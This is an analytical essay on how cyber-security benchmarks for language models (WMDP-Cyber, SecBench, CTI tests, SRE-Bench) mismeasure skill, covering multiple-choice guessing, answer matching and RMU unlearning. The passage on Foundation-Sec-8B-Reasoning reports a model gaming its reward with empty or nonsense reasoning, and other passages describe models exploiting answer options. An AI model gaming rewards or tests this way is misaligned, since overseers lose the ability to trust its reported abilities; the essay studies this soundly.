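The middle column exaggerates the problem for some languages. Between 80% and 88% of the C++ and Rust answers compiled, but the testing program couldn't call them because the model got the function's name, arguments or result type wrong. A model can make that mistake and still understand what the function does. The right-hand column is a better guide, and it still shows a gap of at least 30 percentage points between C and every other language.

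Go was the only language where the model did better in the original language (16%) than in C. Compiled Go programs contain code for scheduling tasks, checking array bounds and reclaiming memory, which the model couldn't turn into plain C. A person reading a compiled Go program would have to recognise this code and ignore it, and items made from C programs can't test that skill.

The task is harder than choosing one of four descriptions, so these percentages don't predict scores on multiple-choice items. The functions were translated from short C functions, so they use few of the distinctive features of Rust or Go. Malware originally written in those languages would probably look even less like the C in most test items.

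## What a fixed set of options does to a code-reading question

Suppose a question shows an assembly loop that adds up the numbers from 5 to 1, and the options are 10, 15, 20 and 40. A solver can pick 15 without doing the addition, because three of the five numbers are odd, so their sum must be odd, and 15 is the only odd option. Without the options, the solver would know from this only that the sum is odd.

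A fixed set of options lets a solver answer a code-reading question by telling the right answer apart from three others, without having to work it out. Any fact that separates them is enough, and such facts are often easy to find in code. The solver may know that a result is negative, or that it can't be larger than 255, long before knowing its exact value.

Options also help a solver who does trace the code. Someone who slips and gets 13 sees that 13 isn't on the list and tries again, but an analyst reading a real program has no list to check against. Language models also use the options this way, according to Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. The models they tested typically worked out an answer first, and if it matched none of the options, they started over or went through the options one by one.

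### Distractors that match tracing errors

A writer can make tracing necessary again by choosing distractors that a solver would reach by making a particular mistake. The following C function adds up three bytes:

```
int h(const int8_t *p) {
    int s = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < 3; i++)
        s += p[i];
    return s;
}
```

If `p` points to the bytes `05 f0 02`, what does `h(p)` return? (A) −11 (B) −9 (C) 245 (D) 247

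An `int8_t` is a signed 8-bit integer, so `f0` stands for −16 and the answer is 5 − 16 + 2 = −9. A solver who reads `f0` as unsigned takes it for 240 and gets 247. Stopping the loop one pass early gives −11, and making both mistakes gives 245. All four options are odd, so the trick that worked on the assembly loop rules none of them out. Each mistake also leads to one of the options, so the list doesn't help the solver notice it.

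The option that takes two mistakes to reach, 245, prevents a subtler kind of guessing. If the writer had used 31 instead, a solver could notice that −9 is close to −11 and exactly 256 away from 247, the usual gap between a signed and an unsigned reading. Only −9 would be related to two other options, so it would probably be the key. With 245 on the list, every option is related to two others.

Partial knowledge still helps, but it has to include some understanding of this code. A solver who knows that `f0` is negative but loses track of the loop can rule out C and D and has an even chance of guessing correctly between the other two.

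Question writers can take distractors from real mistakes instead of inventing them. PythonIO, a set of questions about the output of Python programs, uses wrong answers that 60 open-source models gave.

### The guessing model

A simple formula estimates how much of a score comes from luck:

S = p + (1 − p)/k

If a test-taker can solve a share p of the items and gets 1 in k of the rest right by guessing, where k is the number of options, the score is S = p + (1 − p)/k. Rearranging gives p = (kS − 1)/(k − 1).

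GPT-4 scored 55.3% on WMDP-Cyber, which has 1,987 items with four options each. If it guessed at random on every item it couldn't solve, it solved about 803 items (40%) and guessed about 296 more correctly.

The formula assumes that a test-taker either solves an item or knows nothing about it. Elimination breaks that assumption, because a solver who can rule out two options has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. Distractors that match common mistakes break it in the other direction, since a solver who makes the mistake will confidently pick the wrong answer. The estimate of p depends heavily on which of these happens:

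| On the items it can't solve, the model | Chance of a correct answer | p, if the score is 55.3% |
|---|---|---|
| always falls for a distractor | 0% | 55% |
| guesses among all four options | 25% | 40% |
| rules out one option | 33% | 33% |
| rules out two options | 50% | 11% |

A model that solves more than half of the items could therefore get the same score as one that solves about a tenth.

In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) tested the formula on 27 models and 15 benchmarks, including PythonIO. They asked the same questions with and without options, used the score without options as p, and compared the formula's prediction with the actual score with options. Nearly every model scored higher than predicted. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters gained 30 to 40 percentage points from seeing the options before they reasoned, whereas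 guessing among four options can add at most 25.

Working out a wrong answer and then picking the option closest to it explained only about 23% of the cases in which reasoning models got a question wrong without the options but right with them.

### The same security questions without options

*Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) allows a direct comparison of multiple-choice and open-ended security questions. In capture-the-flag contests, players break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden piece of text. The researchers collected 1,084 players' accounts of how they had solved such challenges. GPT-4 extracted technical points from the accounts and wrote a four-option question about each. The researchers then made an open-ended version of each question by changing "which of the following" to "what"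 and deleting the options. After filtering, they had 1,996 questions in both forms.

The last column shows the score with options that the guessing formula predicts from the score without them:

| Test-taker | With options | Without options | Predicted with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 50.7% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.9% | 51.9% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 86.5% | 36.8% | 52.6% |
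| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.2% | 35.4% | 51.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 79.2% | 30.4% | 47.8% |
| Five student players, on a sample | 63.3% | 32.7% | 49.5% |

Every model scored more than 20 points above the prediction. Assuming GPT-4o would still get right every question it had answered correctly without options, it picked the correct option for three-quarters of the questions it had failed. The options also changed the ranking. Llama 3 was slightly ahead of GPT-4 Turbo with options but 15 points behind without them.

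Part of the gap comes from how the open-ended answers were marked. An answer counted only if it had the same effect as the reference answer without any changes, and some questions have several good answers. In the example that Ji and colleagues print, the solver must find out whether a folder contains files starting with "f" from a system that reports only success or failure, and many commands would do that. The choice of marker mattered less, with GPT-4 Turbo scoring 51.9% when it marked its own answers and 55.3% when a Qwen model marked them.

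The example describes its scenario in prose, so the study is better evidence about security knowledge than about code reading. An open question about a program's output would be easier to mark fairly, because it has only one correct answer.

### Clues in the options

A *choices-only test* measures how much the options alone reveal about the correct answer. The tester shows the model only the options, without the question or the artifact, and counts how often it picks the correct one.

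Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to answer from the options alone. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, where chance is 10%. Without the training it scored 23% on MMLU-Pro, so it had learned some of the clues from other items in the same benchmark. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that three models all chose the correct answer to 405 of the 1,273 questions in the biology part of WMDP without seeing the questions. Three models guessing independently at random would all be correct on about 20.

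In a choices-only test, a knowledgeable model can sometimes work out the question from the options and then answer it, so a correct answer doesn't always mean that the item is badly written. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), models that chose correctly on MMLU had guessed the original question 77% of the time, compared with 13% when they chose wrongly. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) therefore count an item as flawed only if models pick the correct answer but reconstruct the wrong question. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this rule reduced the share of suspect items from 83% to 6%.

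This excuse is much weaker for a code item. A reader could guess from the options −11, −9, 245 and 247 that the question is about signed bytes, but not which bytes the item shows. If a model reliably picks −9 without the artifact, either the options contain a clue or the model has seen the item before.

There is a little evidence about guessing on WMDP-Cyber. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) removed hazardous facts from Llama 3.1 8B, then retrained it on other facts of the same kind to see whether the removed ones came back. Accuracy rose on 21 of the questions they examined and did not rise on another 7. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 questions but only 14% of the 7. Sondej and Yang suspect that the retrained model guessed some of the answers instead of remembering them.

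These percentages are 11 questions out of 21 and 1 out of 7. With numbers this small, chance alone would produce a difference at least this unusual nearly one time in five. Sondej and Yang also got the idea from the data they tested it on. They showed the questions to Claude Opus 4.1, which suggested that the correct answers were often the most detailed, and then they checked the lengths.

The sample also provides little evidence about code items. Sondej and Yang started from a version of WMDP from which other researchers had already removed skill-based questions, which probably left few code items. They then kept only questions with answers shorter than 60 characters.

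One of their examples of a guessable question is about the purpose of the `-max_len` flag in LibFuzzer, a tool that tests programs with random input. The correct answer is "It sets the maximum length of a test input." The flag's name reveals this answer, which also happens to be the shortest option. A choices-only test would miss the clue in the name, since the name appears only in the question.

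Numerical options, such as those for `h`, don't differ in length in a way that hints at the answer. Descriptions of behaviour do, and careful editing can widen the difference. For the question about what the function `g` returns, the key is "a new block containing `a` followed by `b`", which is true only when their combined length is 255 or less. A conscientious reviewer would add that condition to the key, which would make it by far the longest option.

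### What options cannot ask

A question writer can't ask a solver to find an unnamed flaw in `g`, because one of the options names it. The writer could instead ask which line contains the flaw and offer four line numbers, but then the solver only has to check four lines instead of the whole function.

A reviewer may also conclude that the code is safe. Even when "no vulnerability" is the correct option, the solver only has to agree with a suggestion. An item with a single correct option also cannot require a full list of flaws, which for `g` would include the overflow and the missing check on `malloc`.

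A model that must pick a letter also can't express doubt or add conditions, even though the best verdict on `g` may be that it is dangerous unless every caller limits the lengths. Top-logit scoring ignores how confident the model is, so a model that gives the correct option a probability of 30% can earn the same point as one that gives it 99%.

### Why test writers use options anyway

Options make marking automatic, and everyone who marks the same answers gets the same score. Li and colleagues chose the format for WMDP to get an automatic measure that other researchers could easily use. Top-logit scoring also keeps the cost down. Deason and colleagues used options in their malware questions to make results easier to repeat and interpret, and accepted some loss of realism.

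Options can also show what kind of answer the question writer wants. A test-taker could answer "What does `g` do?" with anything from "it copies memory" to a line-by-line account, but four descriptions at the same level of detail show which level the writer expects.

The help that options give can be an advantage in a test for dangerous knowledge. One method that Sondej and Yang tried stopped the model from producing hazardous answers, but the model could still recognise them in multiple-choice questions. An open-ended test would have missed this remaining knowledge. Because the options help, a low score is also stronger evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

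### More options, or "none of the above"

The simplest repair is to add distractors, since blind guessing among ten options is right only 10% of the time. MMLU-Pro was an attempt to do this for MMLU, with GPT-4 Turbo writing the extra distractors. Balepur and colleagues used language models to check both benchmarks for mistakes in how the questions were written. The share of items with implausible distractors rose from 7% in MMLU to 17% in MMLU-Pro, and the share with more than one correct option rose from 10% to 22%. In one item about the change in an element's atomic number, the new distractor "does not change" means the same as the key, "zero".

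Questions that ask for a program's output avoid most of this trouble. A writer can run altered copies of the program, for example with `uint8_t` in place of `int8_t` or `<=` in place of `<`, and use any results that differ from the key as distractors. Each distractor is then certain to be wrong and matches a mistake a solver might make.

Another repair is to make solvers consider that the correct answer may be missing. *WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) does this by replacing one randomly chosen option in each item with "None of the above", which becomes the key only if the original key was the option replaced. If −9 were replaced among the options for `h`, for instance, a solver would have to be sure that −11 is wrong and could no longer just pick the more likely of two negative numbers.

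Across 18 models and six general benchmarks, scores fell by 12.1 points on average, with falls ranging from about 7 points to nearly 20. Elhady and colleagues also let most of the models reason in writing on the three benchmarks derived from MMLU, where the average fall was about 5 points with or without the reasoning. None of the six benchmarks is about security or code.

The fall doesn't show how much the models had relied on elimination, because they may just have tended to avoid the new option. The models averaged about 71% on the original items. On a four-option test, a model with that score that never chose "None of the above" would lose a quarter of its correct answers, about 18 points, which is more than the average fall. Raman and colleagues saw some sign of this avoidance in their own version of the test. A 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model chose "none of the above" in only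 58% of the cases where that was the correct answer, although 85% of its "none of the above" answers were right.

The method works only if every distractor is plainly wrong. If the keyed option is just the best of several acceptable ones, removing it makes the next best correct, and "None of the above" would be the wrong answer. Elhady and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to find such items, about 20% of those in MMLU, and left them unchanged. Many questions about types of flaw would need the same exemption because the labels overlap. If the method removed "integer overflow" from the item about `g`, "out-of-bounds write" would still be a correct answer.

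### Several correct answers

Items with several correct options at least let a solver report more than one flaw. They also make guessing nearly useless, which is why Deason and colleagues offered up to ten options per malware question.

Deason and colleagues' all-or-nothing marking makes scores hard to interpret. A model that judges each of ten options correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, gets the whole item right only 35% of the time. The scores of 23% to 34% on the malware questions could therefore come from models that judge most individual options correctly. They also report a partial-credit score, which is the number of options in both the model's selection and the answer key divided by the number in either. Partial credit suits flaw questions better, because one debatable label would otherwise invalidate the score for the whole item.

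### Free answers, matched or exact

Answer matching, the fix Chandak and colleagues favour, removes the options. The model answers in its own words, and a second model checks whether the answer means the same as a reference answer. This comparison is easier than judging without a reference whether an answer is correct.

Chandak and colleagues tested this on competition mathematics, where a program can check whether answers are correct. They compared each grading method's results with the program's using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that matched answers to a reference reached 0.97. The much larger DeepSeek V3 reached 0.72 when it judged answers without a reference. Multiple-choice results reached only 0.26, mostly because models picked the correct option for problems they couldn't solve without seeing the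 choices.

In Chandak and colleagues' tests, matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when they had options to consider. However, matching needs questions that have a single correct answer and make sense without the options, and they had to drop more than half of the questions when they converted two existing benchmarks. They didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher, for example by giving several answers at once. They suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside as a check.

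Answer matching would suit questions about what code does, where two correct answers can use entirely different words. It would help less with questions about which flaw the code contains, unless the reference answer listed every defensible label.

Questions about output don't need a second model. The tester can delete the options, ask for the number and compare it with the key. A blind guess then almost never succeeds, and the model can no longer detect a wrong trace by finding that its result isn't among the options. The main thing the question must specify is the format, since −9 and `0xfffffff7` are the same 32-bit value. The model also has to write out its answer, because top-logit scoring over four letters no longer works.

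A question can have a number as its answer instead of the name of a flaw. Suppose the solver is shown `g` and must find the smallest value of `nb` that makes `g` write outside the reserved memory when `na` is 250. The answer is 6, because 250 + 6 is the first sum that no longer fits in `n`. The solver can tell from the question that such a value exists, but still has to work out where the overflow begins. The answer is the same whether the catalogue would call the flaw an integer overflow, a truncation or an out-of-bounds write.

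## Testing whether the questions require reasoning or recall

The way a tester collects answers limits how much a model can reason about a question. Li and colleagues scored WMDP-Cyber by taking the answer option with the highest logit, so the model had to work out the answer while processing the prompt, without writing anything.

A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, or processing steps. Zephyr-7B, one of the models Li and colleagues tested, has 32. The assembly loop that adds up the numbers from 5 to 1 produces the totals 5, 9, 12, 14 and 15, each of which depends on the one before. A model that can write the totals down gets each one back as input, so it only has to do one addition at a time. Under top-logit scoring, the model can't write them down and has to fit all five passes into its layers. That may be possible for a loop this short, but the model can't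 work through a loop that runs 1,000 times unless it knows a shortcut, such as the formula n(n + 1)/2. Top-logit scoring therefore favours recall even on questions meant as tracing exercises.

Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, a ready-made version of the benchmark, scores the same questions differently, requiring the model to reply with only "ANSWER:" and a letter. An ordinary model still can't write out a trace of the code before answering. A reasoning model, such as the GPT-5 nano in the sample commands, can work through the code first, because the format restricts only its final reply. Two WMDP-Cyber scores can therefore measure different abilities even when the questions are identical.

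The scoring software also has to find the answer in a model's response. In *CyberMaskQA*, Gaddi, Noh and colleagues (2026) tested four small models on 250 four-option questions about logs and company policies, and told them to reply with only a letter. Three of the models scored between 75.2% and 78.0%, but Ministral-3-8B scored 40.8%. It often justified its answer before giving the letter, so the software missed some answers even when the reasoning was correct. Gaddi and colleagues don't say how often this happened. If Ministral was as accurate as the other three, the software must have missed about 117 of its 250 answers.

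The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* describes a similar problem with DeepHat-V1-7B, a cyber security model that often failed to put its answer on the last line as instructed. Top-logit scoring avoids this problem because it always produces a letter. Without a count of the answers the software couldn't read, anyone comparing scores with and without written reasoning could mistake a wordy model for one that reasons badly.

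### Four tests on one loop

A tester can change an item in four ways to find out how a model answers it. The table applies these changes to the loop that adds the numbers from 5 down to 1, whose options were 10, 14, 15 and 120.

| Change | A model that traces | A model that relies on recall |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the code | Has to guess | May still choose 15 |
| Start at 6 and step by 2 | Answers 12 | Answers 21 or 15 |
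| Rename the label and the counter's register | Still answers 15 | Still answers 15, unless it relied on the names |
| Let the model write out its steps | Improves, especially on longer loops | Improves little |

**Removing the code.** Unlike a choices-only test, this test keeps the question and the options. If a model still scores well above 25%, it doesn't need the artifact for some of the items. The loop question is weak by this measure. Since 15 is the sum of the numbers from 1 to 5 and 120 is their product, a solver who never sees the code can suspect a loop over those numbers and guess between the two.

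A fall to 25% shows that the model was using the code, but perhaps only to recognise a pattern, as a programmer can with the factorial item.

**Changing the answer.** Here is the loop with a different starting value and step:

```
      mov  eax, 0
      mov  ecx, 6
next: add  eax, ecx
      sub  ecx, 2
      jnz  next
```

What does `eax` hold when the loop ends? (A) 10 (B) 12 (C) 15 (D) 21

The total goes 6, 10, 12, and then `ecx` reaches 0, so the answer is B. The wrong answers also help identify the solver's mistake. A solver who takes this for the usual sum of 1 to 6 answers 21, one who remembers the answer to the original item answers 15, and one who traces the code but stops one pass early answers 10.

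The writer should run every changed version, because small edits can have large effects. If the loop started at 5 and counted down by 2, `ecx` would always be odd, so it would go from 1 to −1 without reaching 0 and the loop would never end.

A model that does much worse on the changed items probably answered some of the originals by recall. But the changed code may also be harder, so a writer should keep the amount of work about the same or reduce it. This version takes three passes instead of five, so a wrong answer is unlikely to be due to length. A correct answer doesn't prove that the model traced the code, since 6 + 4 + 2 is twice 1 + 2 + 3 and a solver could adapt the formula.

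Giving credit only if a model gets both versions right is stricter. Random guessing then succeeds on one pair in 16, instead of one item in four.

CyberMaskQA has pairs like this for logs. In one, the question is whether to honour a request to delete someone's data. The answer is no when the records show an active employee, and yes when they show an inactive customer in Paris, because different policies apply. Gaddi and colleagues wanted such variations to test reasoning instead of memorised rules, but they report average accuracy, which doesn't show how often a model got both versions right. For code, the rewritten Juliet programs in *SV-TrustEval-C* come close to this test, although the 50-token limit on answers makes those results hard to interpret.

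One test is to change only the names in a question. The correct answer stays the same, so a fall in accuracy shows that the model was relying on the names. In C, a writer could replace `concat` with `g`. Assembly has fewer names to replace. The label `next` can be given any other name, and `edx` could replace `ecx` in this loop, but some x86 instructions always use particular registers, so the swap isn't safe in every program. A packet has no names, but a writer can change the addresses and recalculate the checksum.

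Changing the names in the code detects only recall that depends on those names. A model that keeps its score may still have recognised the code by its structure. Changing more than the names makes the result harder to interpret. The Pop Quiz study, for example, randomised names and values together, so either change could have caused the fall in accuracy.

Renaming also has to give different things different names. CyberMaskQA includes a version of each item in which general labels such as `USER_ACCOUNT` replace the private details. These versions may not work well as a renaming test, because if a log mentions two users and both get the same label, a solver may no longer be able to tell which of them the question is about.

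One test is to compare a model's scores with and without written reasoning. If the model does better when it can write out its steps, the questions probably take several steps. Those steps may not involve tracing the code, because a model can also use the space to rule out options or recall what an instruction does. If the score doesn't change, the model may be relying on recall, or it may be strong enough to trace a short loop without writing anything.

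A model's written reasoning also doesn't prove that its answer depended on that reasoning. Cisco's researchers saw this while training Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, a cyber security model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. At first, they rewarded it only for correct final answers, and it learned to produce them with empty or nonsensical reasoning. In one example, the reasoning was the single word "No", whatever the prompt. The researchers had to add a penalty for missing or trivial reasoning.

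Varying the number of times the loop runs gives a clearer result. If writing out the steps helps the model a little when the loop runs 3 times and a great deal when it runs 30 times, the model is probably using the writing to trace the code.

### SecBench's reasoning questions

SecBench labels each question as knowledge retention or logical reasoning. Jing and colleagues define a reasoning question as one where the model has to infer the answer from the information given, but GPT-4 assigned the labels by reading each question. Nobody changed the questions to test whether models had to reason to answer them.

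The models did worse on the questions labelled as reasoning, and Jing and colleagues take this as support for their division. But the models also did worse in English than in Chinese, often by a similar or larger margin:

| Model | Knowledge retention | Logical reasoning | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.8% | 82.8% | 92.9% | 83.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.9% | 78.3% | 91.4% | 78.2% |
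| Qwen2 7B | 88.3% | 82.3% | 90.8% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.4% | 70.6% | 80.7% | 65.4% |
| Hunyuan-Turbo | 94.4% | 93.1% | 95.6% | 89.0% |

Language could explain part of the gap if the reasoning questions are more often in English, and the scores by level can't rule this out because they combine both languages. Even a gap within one language would show only that the reasoning questions are harder, not that they require reasoning, since recalling an obscure fact can be just as hard.

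Tencent's Hunyuan-Turbo did almost equally well on reasoning and recall questions. It may reason better than the other models, or it may have seen similar questions in training, which would let it answer reasoning questions from memory. Most of the researchers who wrote the SecBench paper work at Tencent, but nothing in the paper suggests that the company trained the model on the benchmark.

The labels would be more useful alongside the fourth test. If they are accurate, written reasoning should help much more on the questions GPT-4 labelled as requiring reasoning than on the rest.

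### A reasoning model and its non-reasoning counterpart

The January 2026 report on Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning allows a rough version of that comparison. Cisco's researchers had earlier trained Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, which answers directly, from the same base model. They ran both on six multiple-choice tests:

| Test | Questions | Instruct | Reasoning | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
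| SecBench (selection) | 595 | 74.4% | 72.5% | −1.9 |
| CyberMetric | 2,000 | 84.7% | 84.3% | −0.4 |
| MMLU computer security | 100 | 77.0% | 78.2% | +1.2 |
| SecEval (single-answer) | 1,225 | 82.9% | 84.8% | +1.9 |
| CTIBench (threat intelligence) | 2,500 | 65.0% | 69.1% | +4.1 |
| CTI-Reasoning | 200 | 36.4% | 41.1% | +4.7 |

The reasoning model gained most on CTI-Reasoning, a private test whose creators consider almost all of its questions reasoning-intensive. It gained little or nothing on the four tests of general security knowledge, which is what one would expect if they mainly test recall.

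One problem with this comparison is that the prompts asked for the answer on the last line, so the Instruct model could also write out some reasoning first. Another is that the two models had different training. More than a quarter of the two million examples in the reasoning model's first training stage were about cyber security, including multiple-choice questions on types of flaw and attack techniques, so part of its gain on CTIBench could come from extra knowledge.

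The second training stage was meant to improve the model's reasoning, but its score on CTI-Reasoning fell from 44.0% to 41.1%. The benchmark has only 200 questions, so neither that fall nor the 4.7-point gain over the Instruct model is strong evidence of a real difference.

Judging by their descriptions, the six tests also contain little code, so they can't show whether reasoning helps with questions about a loop or a packet. To test this, one could run the same model on the code items in WMDP-Cyber with reasoning on and then off, which would keep the model's knowledge the same.

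### Unlearning as indirect evidence

If researchers can remove a model's security knowledge without harming its general abilities, the questions it then fails presumably depended on that knowledge. Li and colleagues developed an unlearning method called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) for use with WMDP. It trains the model to make the following quantity small, averaged over many tokens:

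L = ‖h(f) − c·u‖² + α‖h(r) − h₀(r)‖²

h(f) is the model's internal activity at one layer when it reads a token of hazardous text. The method pushes this activity towards a random direction u, and c sets how far. In the other half of the formula, h(r) is the activity on a token of ordinary text, and h₀(r) is the same activity before training. This half, weighted by α, keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary text much as it was.

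The ordinary text came from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues found the hazardous text by searching GitHub for terms such as "binary exploitation", "firmware extraction" and "network sniffing", and had a language model pick out the passages with the most detail about attacks.

RMU lowered the scores on WMDP-Cyber nearly to the 25% expected from guessing. The table also gives the scores on two parts of MMLU:

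| Model | WMDP-Cyber | Computer security | College computer science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 44.0% → 28.2% | 65% → 45% | 50% → 49% |
| Yi-34B | 49.7% → 29.0% | 84% → 46% | 63% → 57% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 52.0% → 30.8% | 80% → 58% | 64% → 67% |

After RMU, Zephyr lost more than a third of its score on WMDP-Cyber but only one point in college computer science. This may be because the WMDP-Cyber questions depend on specialised knowledge, which RMU removed, rather than on general reasoning about computers, which it left intact. Alternatively, RMU may make the model malfunction on any security text, in which case the model would fail questions that require careful tracing as well as those that require a single fact.

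Li and colleagues write that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it changes only three layers. As evidence for removal, they report that a simple classifier trained to find the correct option from the unlearned model's internal activity did only slightly better than chance. But the classifier would also fail if security text scrambled the activity that carries the answer.

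Later work mostly supports the malfunction reading. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) replaced one wrong option in each of a set of MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a common term in the biology texts used for unlearning. The RMU model's accuracy was 19% lower than the original model's, although an out-of-place wrong option should, if anything, make a question easier. Dang and colleagues conclude that unlearning hides knowledge instead of erasing it, and that terms from the hazardous text act as triggers. They tested a biological term, so the size of the effect may differ for security terms.

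They also found that adding random noise during unlearning recovered about a third of the lost accuracy on these questions, while WMDP scores stayed low. This suggests that stray trigger words don't fully explain the low WMDP scores.

In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied RMU to Zephyr-7B with a random 5% of the hazardous texts, repeating them more times to compensate. Accuracy on WMDP-Cyber fell to 26.7%, almost the same as the 26.4% they got with all the texts. If the model failed because it had lost the particular facts in those texts, accuracy should have fallen much less with a twentieth of them, unless the texts are very repetitive.

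For biology, Pal and colleagues removed everything from the texts except keywords. Training on these lists still produced most of the effect, although they contain hardly any facts to forget. When given the beginning of a biology text to continue, the unlearned models produced strings of symbols or repeated words, whereas someone who had never studied biology would still write in sentences.

Pal and colleagues also took models that had unlearned the WMDP material through a different method, NPO, and trained them on 600 school mathematics problems or news articles. The models regained some of their lost accuracy. Mathematics problems don't contain information about exploits, so the knowledge must still have been in the model.

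### What scores by category could settle

The total scores don't show which WMDP-Cyber items the unlearned models failed. Zephyr's correct answers fell from about 874 to 560. Suppose RMU didn't change Zephyr's answers to the 881 items on source code, assembly and packets, but reduced it to guessing on the other 1,106. Guessing would give about 277 correct answers, leaving 283 correct among the 881, or 32%. Zephyr would then have scored 32% on those 881 items before unlearning too, and 53% on the rest.

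The same calculation for all three models gives believable figures:

| Model | Artifact items, before and after | Other items, before | Other items, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 32% | 53% | 25% |
| Yi-34B | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 38% | 63% | 25% |

The totals are consistent with a fall in every category, such as from 44% to 28% for Zephyr. They are equally consistent with unlearning having had no effect on the code and packet items, where a low score would be unsurprising for models that can't write anything down. The 15.8-point fall is therefore no evidence that these items test recall.

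Li and colleagues report only total scores. Separate scores for the artifact items, before and after unlearning, would narrow the possible explanations. If accuracy on these items held steady, answering them would have to depend on something RMU doesn't affect. If it fell from well above 25% to chance, malfunction would be a more likely explanation than removal of knowledge, because a model can learn what `jnz` does without tutorials on firmware extraction.

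The prompt alone may cause the malfunction. The example prompt that Li and colleagues print introduces its multiple-choice questions as "about biology". If the WMDP-Cyber prompt names its subject in the same way, even a question about a plain loop is labelled as security. A tester could give the unlearned model the loop from this section twice, labelled once as computer science and once as cyber security. The code and the correct answer would be the same, so any consistent difference in the model's answers over many such items would come from the label.

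Scores by category would also be less precise than the total. If the items are a random sample of the questions someone could have written, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the score and n the number of items. For a score of 50% on the 283 assembly items, this gives about 6 points either way. On all 1,987 items it would be about 2 points, and on the 100 questions in college computer science about 10.

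A margin of 6 points is small enough to tell whether Zephyr started at 44% or 32% on assembly, but too large for fine comparisons between categories. If a model scored 50% on assembly and 55% on packets, the margin on the difference would be about 8 points, so the gap could easily be chance. Averaging five runs of a model, as Cisco's researchers did, doesn't reduce this error, because the questions are the same every time.

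Tests that change the items can be more precise, because they compare each item with its own altered version. Suppose a model gets 40 of the 283 assembly items right only in the original version and 12 right only in the altered one. The net loss is 28 items, or 10 percentage points, and the margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(40 + 12), which is 14 items, or 5 percentage points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain that loss, but a loss of 3 percentage points with the same margin would be inconclusive.

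## What the scores say about analysing real programs with tools

A question about the function `g` presents `g` already cut out of its program. An analyst with a stripped program of 17,000 lines first has to find `g` among hundreds of unnamed functions, without knowing whether any of them has a flaw.

An analyst might start by opening the program in a decompiler and looking at every call to `memcpy`. For `g`, the analyst might find that the two lengths come from an incoming network message, and hypothesise that a message with lengths of 250 and 10 will make the program reserve 4 bytes and copy 260. The analyst can test this with a debugger, a tool that pauses a running program and shows its registers and memory. If `malloc` receives a 4, the hypothesis was right. If the program rejects the message, the analyst has probably missed a check and has to keep looking. A multiple-choice item covers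 one step of this work, reading the function, and the solver can't run anything to test an idea.

Some programs also resist analysis. In a simple defence, the program looks for a debugger and quits if it finds one, and an analyst can disable this by changing a single instruction. A stronger defence keeps the code encrypted and calculates the decryption key partly from signs that a debugger is present. Running the program under a debugger then produces the wrong key, so the analyst has no check to remove.

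### SRE-Bench

SRE-Bench, which *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* introduced in August 2026, tests the whole reverse engineering process. Reverse engineering experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 programs that average 16,900 lines. They keep the source code private so that models can't have seen it in training.

| Type of program | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Network client | Work out its encrypted protocol and use it to talk to a live server |
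| Game | Trigger six hidden behaviours that never occur in normal play |
| File compressor | Write the missing decompressor |
| Simulated malware | Write a tool that removes its effects and leaves other files alone |
| Device firmware | Gain control of the device in six stages |

Each type has a version in C, C++, Rust and Go, except the firmware, which has no Go version. The researchers compiled each of the three firmware programs in two ways and each of the other 16 programs in 16 ways, half of them with protection against analysis. This produced 262 binaries, or compiled programs. Each binary has six tasks, and software marks all 1,572.

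The tasks have no answer options, and guessing is almost useless. A decompressor must reproduce the original files byte for byte, and a cleanup tool that damages any file from before the infection scores zero. The tasks can still contain clues, such as the label on the factorial function. In an early version, a model found one hidden behaviour by searching the binary for readable text, and the researchers had to remove the name the model had found.

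Five models took the test as *agents*, which means that they could run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. They had Ghidra, a debugger and other standard tools, and could take up to 500 steps or six hours per binary. These were the results in August:

| Model | Average score per binary | All six tasks solved | No task solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% | 31.5% | 16.1% |
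| Claude Opus 5 | 31.8% | 12.5% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.1% | 3.8% | 56.5% |
| Grok 4.5 | 7.6% | 0.9% | 73.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4% | 0% | 82.8% |

The percentages leave out runs in which the model refused the task or ran out of context. Vals AI's *SRE Bench*, a public leaderboard, counts those runs as failures. Counting them that way makes little difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, which fully solved 80 binaries. That is 31.5% of the 254 with a gradable run, or 30.5% of all 262.

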